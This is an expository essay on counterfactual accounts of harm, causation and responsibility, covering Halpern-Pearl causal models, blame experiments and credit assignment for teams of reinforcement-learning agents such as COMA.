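Suppose that without treatment, half the patients with a disease recover and half die. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. With treatment 1, half of the unaffected 40% die, as they would have without treatment. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 80%.

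Richens and colleagues assume that recovering untreated, resisting treatment 1 and being allergic to treatment 2 are independent. If the default is no treatment, treatment 2 harms the allergic patients who would have recovered untreated, who make up 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of all patients. Treatment 1 harms nobody, which may explain why doctors prefer it.

If treatment 2 is the default instead, treatment 1 harms the patients who die after it but would have survived treatment 2. They make up 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 16%. Treatment 2 now harms nobody, because no action can do worse than itself. The same calculation for every default gives:

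| Default | Harmed by no treatment | Harmed by treatment 1 | Harmed by treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0% |

A clinical trial couldn't confirm these figures, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 would harm nobody if everyone allergic to it would have died untreated, but it would harm 20% of patients if they would all have recovered. The recovery rates would be the same in both cases.

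### Agents that maximise expected utility

An agent that only maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. For example, if treatment 1 benefits 30% of patients and harms none compared with no treatment, while treatment 2 benefits 40% and harms 10%, the agent is indifferent between them.

Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures the agent's aversion to harm. If λ is 1 and the default is to give no treatment, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. If the default is treatment 2, treatment 1 scores 0.64 and treatment 2 scores 0.8, so the agent would prescribe treatment 2 instead.

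They also prove a more general result about objectives that depend only on what actually happens. Under mild conditions, for any such objective there is some change in the effects of actions after which maximising it can lead to needless harm, even if the agent retrains. Harm is needless if another action has at least as much expected utility and causes less harm. If the agent already maximises the person's own expected utility, the result applies only when the less harmful action has exactly the same expected utility, because no action can have more than the one the agent chose.

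Near-ties probably matter more in practice. Richens and colleagues used a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the default. They found that a dose slightly below the most effective one caused 90% less harm and was only 2% less effective. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that an action can have a better average outcome than another and still leave a large share of people worse off.

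Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has put $80 into an investment that will pay back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the payout, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never adds the $10, because it can always do better by resizing or cancelling the investment. If the assistant instead penalises harm, and the default action is to leave the investment alone, it adds the $10 when λ is above about 12 and multiplies the investment by 20 when λ is lower.

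This result also depends on the default. If the default were to return the $80, cancelling would have no expected harm, but adding the $10 would have an expected harm of about $27 because the investment might still do badly.

### A default utility instead of a default action

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility, a level of well-being with which they compare the person's actual outcome. In their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

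- The outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

For the second condition they use Halpern's definition of causation, which can hold some facts fixed, as in the case of Suzy and Billy.

To measure the amount of harm, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, take the lower of the default utility d and the utility u′ of the better outcome, and subtract the actual utility u:

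max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

Suppose the customary tip for a meal is $20. A diner who has only $5 and leaves $1 harms the waiter by $4, not $19, since $5 was the most the waiter could have received. A diner who has $30 and leaves $20 does no harm.

For the two treatments, they take being cured as the default and compare each option with all the others. Treatment 1 then harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. The 20% consists of 16% whom another option would have saved and 4% who would have died under any option. Treatment 2 counts as harming that 4% because it killed them before the disease would have. The difference in harm therefore comes entirely from patients who could not have been saved, which seems an unlikely reason for doctors to prefer treatment 1.

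Beckers and colleagues object to using no treatment as the default, because a doctor who treated nobody would then count as harming nobody. Under their definition, treating nobody would harm the 46% of patients who would die untreated but whom at least one treatment would save. The objection is strong against a rule that only minimises harm, but weaker against one that subtracts λ times the harm from the utility, because that rule prefers no treatment to treatment 2 only if λ is above 3.

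In reply, Richens and colleagues point out that treatment 1 leaves no patient worse off than no treatment would. They say doctors would usually call such a drug less effective for some patients, not harmful to them.

### Failures to help

The comparative account wrongly counts some failures to help as harm. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) gives the standard example, in which Batman doesn't give Robin a set of golf clubs. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman hasn't harmed him.

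Both newer definitions can give the right answer, one by treating keeping the clubs as the default action and the other by using the utility of not having them as the default utility. Both also allow for exceptions, such as a shop assistant who harms a customer by withholding clubs the customer has paid for.

Two people who do the same thing can cause different amounts of harm under this measure if their default actions differ. Suppose a patient with the disease described above dies untreated, and treatment 1 would have had a 60% chance of saving them. If a doctor had a duty to give treatment 1 and didn't, the default is treatment 1 and the expected harm is 0.6. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero.

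Richens and colleagues also describe a case where the two definitions conflict. Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. She doesn't know that Eve is about to rob him, or that Eve wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, Bob's default utility must be higher than his utility afterward. But then Alice has harmed him too, because giving him the clubs would have prevented the robbery.

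This is a good argument for default actions, which can differ from person to person. Alice's default can be to keep her clubs, and Eve's can be to leave Bob alone. A default utility is defined for Bob, so the same one applies to everyone who affects him.

### Harms that a backup would have caused

Suppose that Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the comparative account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Immerman notes in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that cases like this have led some philosophers to suggest giving up the notion of harm.

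Beckers and colleagues treat the cannonball like Billy's rock. They hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill Batman, so they count the heart attack as harm. Richens and colleagues' basic definition gives the wrong answer here, but their second version ignores some of the routes by which an action affects the outcome. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, this version can ignore Alice's effect on Eve and count the robbery as harm.

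The modeller has to decide when to ignore harm that an action prevents. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who takes $1 from Bob, which stops another thief from taking $2, with a person who shoots a captive dead to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure. Richens and colleagues ignore the prevented theft but count the prevented death by torture, so they conclude that the thief harms Bob but the shooter doesn't harm the captive. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result.

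Their own definition avoids that decision but can imply harm where there seems to be none. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, an officer could try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed a soldier he couldn't have saved.

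### Comparing more than two options

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparisons of harm can go round in a circle. They imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the rest |
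| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

Strong antibiotics harm at most half of patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics harm at most half compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds compared with no treatment. A hospital that switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than with no treatment.

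The ranking is circular because the default changes after each switch. If the default were always to leave patients untreated, each option would have a single harm score and the ranking would be consistent. The example also counts how many patients each treatment harms, not how badly.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which never gives a circular ranking and needs no assumption about how the same patient would respond to different treatments. But the result depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. Two of their sets of utilities rank the three options in opposite orders, even though they agree on the order of the outcomes.

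Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend preferences that depend on what would have happened under a different choice in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if people rank complete descriptions that include the outcome of every option. Preferences can become circular when people rank only actual outcomes and their ranking changes with the options available.

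They also discuss a rule that seems absurd in Russian roulette because it prefers a one-in-six chance of death to a one-in-seven chance. They argue that, with the same numbers, the rule could be reasonable for a judge deciding whether to require cash bail. Bail would prevent a rearrest for 14% of defendants but cause one for 12%, and the judge might give more weight to harm caused by the state. Consistency therefore doesn't determine how to weigh harm.

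### Who sets the default

Custom sometimes determines the default action. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect one, but not in much of Europe. Custom is a reasonable guide when people rely on it, but it could also excuse mistreatment that has become normal.

The law can set a default by giving people duties, as it does for doctors. *AUDITA* (2026), an auditing system for groups of AI agents, also uses duties to decide which failures to act can count as causes. However, Beckers and colleagues point out that if professional guidelines are the default, a doctor who follows them counts as doing no harm even if the patient has a rare allergic reaction to the drug. Richens and colleagues would use no treatment as the default here, which is sensible because a doctor can do their duty and still give a drug that hurts the patient.

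The default can also depend on what the affected person finds acceptable. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery restores full health, worth 1, but kills 2% of patients. If the patient finds anything less than full health unacceptable, Beckers and colleagues would set the default utility at 1. The expected harm is then about 0.5 for medication and at most 0.02 for surgery. If the patient has grown used to the medication, they would set the default at 0.5, and the expected harm is then zero for medication and 0.01 for surgery.

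They give no general rule for choosing a default, and their defaults can look chosen to fit the answer. For the two treatments, they use being cured as the default because effective treatments exist. But when a hospital could save five patients by taking a healthy visitor's organs, they use each person's current state of health, so refusing to take the organs harms nobody. If being cured were the default here too, refusing would harm all five patients. Their verdict that refusing harms nobody is surely right, but their choice of default doesn't explain why.

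Designers of AI systems have a stake in which default action is chosen. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. The manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten seconds to take over, so the car doesn't alert its driver, Bob, and steers into a fence, which injures him less than the collision would have. Bob claims he could have steered to safety. If he is right, the car harmed him compared with alerting him, even though it helped him compared with doing nothing.

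Hospitals could face similar disputes. Suppose a diagnostic system is more accurate than doctors overall but misses a tumour that a doctor would probably have found. The patient's family would compare the outcome with a doctor's diagnosis, while the hospital might compare it only with outcomes that were possible under its policy of using the system. Each side gains from its own comparison, so it would be better for a regulator to set the default before anything goes wrong.

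Some recent work leaves the default to the designer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows how to use an AI system's behaviour to bound the harm the system expects a decision to cause, relative to a given default. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a safeguard that withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated risk of a harmful event too much. The default is to withhold, and the paper warns that this assumes withholding is safe. If the system withheld a correct warning about a gas leak, this measure would record no harm.

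## Responsibility when several causes would each have sufficed

In the Batman example, the heart attack killed him before the cannonball could, but sometimes several causes take effect at once. During a siege in London, three police marksmen shot an armed man in the brain, heart and liver, and the post-mortem found that each wound could have killed him by itself. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) uses the case as a real example of overdetermination, in which several causes are present and each would have been enough for the outcome. If any one marksman had not fired, the man would still have died, so under the but-for test none of the three shots caused his death.

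### Causal models and the 11–0 vote

Any verdict on such a case depends on what would have happened if people had acted differently. A structural causal model states the assumptions about this as variables and equations for how they affect one another. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes, M is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and F is 1 if the forest burns; each is 0 otherwise. If either the lightning or the match is enough to start a fire, the equation is F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is F = min(L, M).

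To find out what would have happened without the match, we set M to 0, leave the other equations alone and recalculate F. Suppose lightning struck and the arsonist dropped the match. Without the match, the forest still burns under the first equation but not under the second. Anything we treat as given in the model, such as the oxygen in the air or the arsonist's motives, can't count as a cause.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern consider an election in which all 11 voters choose the same candidate. The model has one variable for each vote, and the candidate needs six votes to win. If any one voter had switched, the candidate would still have won 10–1, so no voter is a cause under the but-for test. The duplicate datasets A and A' had leave-one-out values of zero for the same reason. If the candidate had won 6–5, each of their six voters would have passed the test.

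### Testing for dependence after changing other facts

Halpern and Judea Pearl solve this by asking whether the outcome would depend on a voter if some other facts were different. If five of the 11 had voted for the rival, the result would have been 6–5, and each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive. Any voter could be among those six, so all 11 are causes of the victory.

Without limits on which facts we may change, this test would find too many causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If we remove Suzy's throw, the outcome depends on Billy's, so the test would count his throw as a cause even though he didn't break the bottle. A model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle can't distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's, because its equation has the same form as the one for the lightning and the match. Halpern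 and Pearl therefore add a variable for each rock that represents whether it hits the bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, and Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's doesn't hit.

Their 2005 definition lets us give other variables values they never had, subject to a check. With the suspected cause in place, the outcome must still happen whichever of those changes we make and whichever of the remaining variables we hold at their actual values. Billy's throw fails this check. If we remove Suzy's throw and hold Billy's hit at its actual value, "no hit", the bottle survives even though Billy throws. Suzy's throw passes, because without Billy's throw the bottle breaks when she throws and survives when she doesn't.

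*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposes a simpler rule, under which we may freeze other facts as they actually were but may not change them. Suzy's throw is still a cause, because once we freeze the fact that Billy's rock hit nothing, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. No set of frozen facts makes the bottle's breaking depend on Billy's throw, so his throw is not a cause.

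Under this rule, no single voter in the 11–0 election is a cause by themselves. The result changes only if six people switch, so any six voters are jointly a cause, and each voter is part of one. The lightning and the match are likewise a joint cause if either was enough to start the fire, but two separate causes if the fire needed both.

The stricter 2015 rule also removes some odd results. Suppose a candidate wins 17–2. Under the 2005 definition, the 17 supporters' votes are causes of the victory and the two opponents' votes are not. Now add a third candidate who receives no votes. If eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the newcomer, the winner would have led 9 to 8, and one opponent switching to the newcomer would have produced a tie. The 2005 definition therefore makes each opponent's vote a cause of the winner's victory, even though they voted against the winner. Under the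 2015 rule, their votes are not causes, because nobody actually voted for the third candidate.

### Degrees of responsibility

Calling all 11 voters causes hides the difference between an 11–0 win and a 6–5 win. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of responsibility:

1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts we must change to make the outcome depend on the person. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters have to switch before a given vote is decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, k is 0 and each winning voter's degree is 1. Anyone who is not a cause has a degree of 0.

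Engineers can also use the degree of responsibility to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If any one of three components can do a job, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system keeps working when any two fail. A degree of 1 means the system has no backup for that component.

To compute Shapley values, we can treat the people who voted for the winner as the players and let v(S) be 1 if the votes in S are enough to win and 0 otherwise. In an 11–0 vote, if we add the voters in random order, the sixth completes the majority and gets credit of 1. Each of the 11 is equally likely to be sixth, so each has a Shapley value of 1/11. In a 6–5 vote there are only six players, so each gets 1/6.

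| Result | Degree of responsibility | Sum over winning voters | Shapley value | Sum over winning voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1.83 | 1/11 | 1 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 100–99 | 1 | 100 | 1/100 | 1 |
| 1–0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the Shapley values add up to 1, because they divide one victory among the people who produced it. Degrees of responsibility don't divide a total, so several people can each have a degree of 1. A degree of 1 means that a person could have changed the result alone, as each of the six voters on the winning side could in a 6–5 election.

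The difference matters when someone has to pay. Suppose Suzy and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment. If either rock was enough to break it, each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and charging each child that fraction of the price raises $100. If it took both rocks, each has a degree of 1, and the same rule would raise $200. The Shapley value charges each child $50 in both cases, so it can't show whether either child could have saved the bottle by not throwing.

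American courts don't follow either method exactly. Chockler and Halpern note that under a standard legal principle, a second wrongdoer doesn't reduce the responsibility of the first. If Billy has no money, the bottle's owner can recover the whole $100 from Suzy.

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that someone who voted with the majority in a 100–99 election may reasonably feel less responsible than the only voter in a 1–0 election, though both have a degree of responsibility of 1. They say they plan to distinguish these cases with a definition based on the Shapley value.

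Neither method reflects how much each person contributed when every contribution was necessary. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100 pounds. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. Chockler and Halpern give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, since the porch would have held without either load. They suggest weighting the variables so that the larger load counts for more. That wouldn't help here, because the weights only matter when some other fact has to change first. The Shapley value is also 1/2 for each person.

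### Blame and what the agent knew

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know all the facts, which the people involved often didn't. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew. To calculate it, we list the situations the person considered possible, multiply the degree of responsibility in each by its probability, and add up the results:

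blame = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in it)

Suppose ten marksmen in a firing squad shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle contains a live bullet. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. If none of them knows who has the live bullet and all think each rifle is equally likely to hold it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

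The degree of blame depends on what knowledge we assume the agent had. If a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies, the doctor's blame is 0 based on what the doctor actually believed, but high based on what the doctor would have known after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. A lawyer for the patient's family would argue for the second calculation.

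Blame also depends on when it is assessed. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from Glenn Shafer, Joe sprays insecticide on a cornfield, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300. Before anyone knows whether Glenn will fall ill, there is a 10% chance that the spraying will make the difference, so Joe's blame is 0.1 and the expected damage is $30. After Glenn catches a cold, we can rule out the 70% of cases in which he stays well. The spraying made the difference in a third of the remaining cases, so Joe's blame is 1/3 and the damage is $100. The two amounts are consistent, since paying $100 in 30% of cases costs $30 on average. A court that waits for someone to fall ill should therefore use the larger amount.

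### The NESS test

Lawyers have their own answer to overdetermination, the NESS test, which H. L. A. Hart and Antony Honoré first described and Richard Wright developed. Under this test, an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. As Halpern explains it, the events in the set must all have actually happened and together been enough for the outcome, and the set must not have been enough without the event in question.

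Each vote in the 11–0 election passes the test because it belongs to a set of six votes, which is enough to win, and removing it leaves five, which is not enough. Each marksman's shot in the London siege also passes, because it is a sufficient set by itself. The test leaves the surplus causes out of the set, so it doesn't require imagining that anyone else voted differently or held their fire.

Cases with a backup cause are harder. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots and kills her before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking seem to form a sufficient set of conditions for Pamela's death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright replies that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect, but she was already dead by then.

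Halpern objects that this extra condition adds nothing to sufficiency in the ordinary sense. Once Pamela has drunk the tea, she will die whether or not she is still alive when the poison starts to work. And if the set needs this condition, it may also need the conditions that she wasn't immune and that nobody gave her an antidote. Without a definition of "sufficient", we can't tell which conditions the set should include.

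Wright's condition does identify the right fact, though. It plays the same role as the variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle, and Halpern's own treatment of the poisoning includes it. The test still needs a definition of sufficiency, which structural equations can supply. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives a version of the NESS test that uses causal models. This version agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition under certain conditions, which hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered.

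### Omissions and what is normal

All of these tests count far too many failures to act as causes. Suppose a homeowner goes away in hot weather, a neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and the flowers die. The flowers would have survived if the weather had been cool or the neighbour had watered them, so the heat and the neighbour's failure both pass the but-for test. But the flowers would also have survived if anyone else in the street had watered them, so every other resident's failure passes too.

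Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, deal with this by ranking situations according to how normal they are. "Normal" can mean usual, or it can mean in line with a law, promise or moral rule. An imagined situation can show that something was a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. If several causes qualify, the best one is the cause whose imagined alternative is most normal. Philosophers disagree about the flowers, and Halpern and Hitchcock show that each view corresponds to a different ranking:

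| View of omissions | How normal it would be for the neighbour to water the flowers | The neighbour's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes | Less normal than not watering them | Not a cause |
| Always causes | About as normal as cool weather | As much a cause as the heat |
| Secondary causes | Normal enough to count, but less normal than cool weather | A weaker cause than the heat |
| Causes if there was a duty | Normal only if the neighbour had promised or was expected to | A cause only in that case |

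Duty therefore plays much the same role here as it did in choosing a default action for measuring harm. If a patient in a large hospital goes untreated, any of 100 doctors could have helped, but only the one assigned to the patient counts as a cause, because only that doctor had a duty to treat the patient.

Normality rankings can also distinguish cases with identical equations. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it. The person survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of survival, which most people would deny. Showing that it is a cause requires comparing what happened with a situation in which the assassin does poison the coffee, and Halpern and Hitchcock rule out that comparison because poisoning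 isn't normal.

In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, people read about an administrative assistant and a professor who each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none for an urgent message. Only assistants are allowed to take pens. People rated their agreement from −3 to 3, averaging 2.2 for the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 for the same claim about the assistant. If either had not taken a pen, one would have been left, so the but-for test can't explain the difference in ratings.

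The effect was weaker when another group repeated the study. On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 4.05 for the professor, which is close to neutral, and 2.51 for the assistant. When the researchers changed the story so that the professor was also allowed to take pens, the professor's average fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53. The assistant had done the same thing in both versions, so people apparently judged each cause partly by comparison with the other.

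### How people divide responsibility

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, tested the formula 1/(k + 1) against people's judgments by having 69 people play a game in teams with three computer players. In each of ten rounds, everyone had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. The participants then saw all four answers and whether the team had won, and rated each player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10.

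Each participant played under one of three rules. The team won if its errors added up to no more than 6, if no player was off by more than 2, or if at least one player was exactly right. The researchers compared the ratings with three predictions: that responsibility matches the size of a player's error, that it follows the but-for test, or that it follows Chockler and Halpern's formula. Under the second rule, for example, a team with these errors loses:

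| Player | Kathy | Mark | Toby | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rating predicted by size of error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rating predicted by the but-for test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rating predicted by Chockler and Halpern's formula | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

John and Toby each made an error large enough to lose the round on its own, so neither is responsible under the but-for test. The median correlation between the predictions and each person's ratings was 0.61 for Chockler and Halpern's formula, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for the size of the error. The formula best fitted the ratings of 52 of the 69 people, and the size of the error best fitted those of the other 17.

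The formula still did not fully explain people's ratings, which tended to rise gradually with the size of the error, even under rules where only crossing a threshold mattered. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that a weighted version might do better, and later experiments found other influences that the formula leaves out.

How much people blame someone also depends on the number of ways that person could have made a difference. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, studied teams in which some members could replace each other while others had to succeed together. People assigned more blame to a player who failed when a partner who depended on that player had succeeded than when a possible replacement had succeeded. The formula's result depends only on the shortest route to making a difference, so the number of routes does not affect it. Lagnado and colleagues added a second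 factor, how important a person seemed to the outcome before anyone acted, and found support for it in a new experiment.

Expectations also affect how people assign responsibility. In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum (2015) asked people about 170 committee votes that varied in committee size, party membership, the number of votes needed and who voted which way. People held voters more responsible the closer they were to being decisive, as the formula implies, but also when they voted against their own party or the majority. But in three later experiments, reported in *Lucky or clever*, Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018) found that an unexpected action could earn more credit or less, depending on whether it suggested that the person would do well in future.

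People's ratings therefore combine a person's effect on the outcome with a judgment of the person. We should expect a formula that assigns blame by effect alone to disagree with these ratings, but that is no reason to think the formula is wrong. A court or an engineer may want to keep the effect and the judgment separate.

### Choosing the model

All these methods depend on a causal model, so critics can object that they only move the choice of baseline into building the model. In the 11–0 vote, for example, suppose five of the voters always follow their party leader, and the modeller represents them with a single variable. Changing that one variable turns the result into 6–5, which makes each of the other six voters decisive. Their degree of responsibility is then 1/2 instead of 1/6, although the actual votes are the same.

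An extra variable can even remove a cause. In Halpern's forest fire example, lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough to start the fire. Suppose we add a variable B, which is 1 if the match drops and no lightning strikes, and change the fire's equation so that the forest burns if L (lightning) or B is 1. The new model makes the same predictions as the old one. Lightning did strike, so B is 0, and if we freeze B at 0, the fire depends on the lightning. The fire doesn't depend on the match, whichever variables we freeze. Lightning is therefore the only cause in the new model, and the arsonist's match is not part of any cause.

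Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which values the other variables can take. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 is enough to kill the fish. Under the older definitions, B is a cause if A could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped all 100 kilograms or none. Under the 2015 rule, B is not a cause in either case, though Halpern notes that the law is typically meant to hold B partly responsible.

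Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage. When a drunk 18-year-old dies in a car crash, most people blame the drinking, a road engineer may blame a sharp bend, and a politician may blame the legal drinking age. Each is looking for something to change and can build a model around it. Lawyers already argue over which description of events is right, and with a formal model they can see exactly where they disagree. The choice of model is also not completely free, because once people agree on the variables, the equations are either right or wrong. Halpern and Hitchcock add that we should look for objectivity in those equations and not in verdicts about responsibility, which depend partly on norms.

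This is a good reply in the river case, where inspecting A's equipment could settle which amounts were possible. It is weaker in the fire case, because both models are accurate and no experiment can favour one of them. The model with the extra variable would also help the arsonist's defence. Halpern defends that model on the grounds that someone who adds B must care only whether lightning caused the fire. That may be true of a meteorologist, but a court trying the arsonist cares about the match. The purpose of the inquiry has to determine the variables, just as it had to determine the reference input for explaining a prediction.

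Rankings of normality give the modeller still more freedom. Halpern concedes that anyone can reject any causal claim by ranking what actually happened as more normal than every alternative. The best protection against this is a standard that existed before the dispute. For example, a seat belt that breaks in a crash can count as a cause of the driver's death if it was weaker than the law requires. If it met the legal standard, the blame falls on the circumstances of the crash.

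## Teams of agents: credit in training and blame after failure

A team of AI agents may take hundreds of actions before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. Developers want to give each agent the right credit during training and to find out which agent to fix when the team fails. Both require deciding what an agent might have done instead.

### Difference rewards and COMA

Developers often train a team with one reward that all its agents share. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, points out that an agent then earns as much for repeating a teammate's work, or for achieving nothing, as it does for useful work. The difference reward, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed in 1999, is the team's result minus the result it would have had if agent i had taken a default action:

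Dᵢ = r(s, a) − r(s, a with aᵢ replaced by cᵢ)

Here r is the team's reward when the agents take the joint action a in state s, and cᵢ is agent i's default action. If the default is to do nothing, Dᵢ is the leave-one-out value of the agent's action.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, wanted to avoid choosing a default, which they call difficult in many applications. Their method, COMA, subtracts an average over all the actions the agent might have taken:

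Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) × Q(s, a with aᵢ replaced by a′)

A neural network called a critic estimates Q, the team's expected total reward from this point on. The agent's policy, πᵢ, gives the probability of each action a′.

Suppose a warehouse robot can stand idle, carry a small box or carry a large one, while its teammates' actions stay the same. It chooses these actions 20%, 20% and 60% of the time, and the average result is 8.

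| Robot's action | Team's result | Credit if the default is idling | Credit if the default is the large box | Credit under COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands idle | 4 | 0 | −6 | −4 |
| Carries the small box | 6 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Carries the large box | 10 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Carrying the small box earns credit in one column and blame in the other two. But each column subtracts a single baseline from all three results, so the ranking of the actions and the gaps between them are the same in every column. The robot therefore learns to carry the large box with any of the three baselines.

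The robot's credit under COMA also changes as it learns. If it learns to carry the large box every time, the average result rises to 10 and its credit falls to 0. This does no harm in training, because the robot has nothing left to learn, but it would be a bad way to pay a reliable worker. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) nevertheless lists a similar property as desirable, namely that an action the policy would have taken anyway should get less credit.

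### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

COMA is a policy gradient method. After each action, it adjusts the policy by the action's credit multiplied by the gradient of log π(a), which is the direction that makes the action more likely. Subtracting a number b that doesn't depend on the agent's action changes the average adjustment by

−b × Σ π(a) × ∇ log π(a) = −b × ∇ Σ π(a) = −b × ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general rule that a baseline can be anything that does not depend on the agent's own action.

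Subtracting a baseline makes the training signal less noisy. Suppose an agent picks each of two actions half the time, and the team scores 101 after the first and 99 after the second. If the gradients are ½ and −½, multiplying them by the raw scores gives adjustments of 50.5 and −49.5. These average 0.5, but the agent needs many trials to detect that average. With a baseline of 100, the credits are 1 and −1, and both adjustments are exactly 0.5. If the baseline also takes into account the teammates' actual actions, subtracting it removes much of the noise caused by variation in those actions.

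A poor default action therefore doesn't mislead the agent about a single choice, but it can leave more noise than a good one. The developer also has to know what would have happened under the default, and a learned estimate may be unreliable for an action the agent never takes. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) instead selects the default from the agent's past experience.

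Researchers who train teams of language models also need a baseline that does not depend on the action it is used to judge. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a pair in which one model, the Thinker, helps another, the Solver. The Thinker's credit depends on how much better the pair does than the Solver alone, so the Solver's solo attempt must not use anything the Thinker has just written.

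### Difference rewards over many steps

The guarantee covers one choice in one situation. When an agent receives a difference reward at every step, its early actions change the later situations and therefore the later baselines. Suppose a firefighting robot can put out a small fire now, which prevents 1 unit of burning, or let 1 unit burn and then prevent 3 units at the next step. Its difference rewards add up to 1 if it acts at once and 3 if it waits, although the forest loses more when it waits. COMA avoids this problem in principle, because its critic estimates the team's whole future reward from the current situation.

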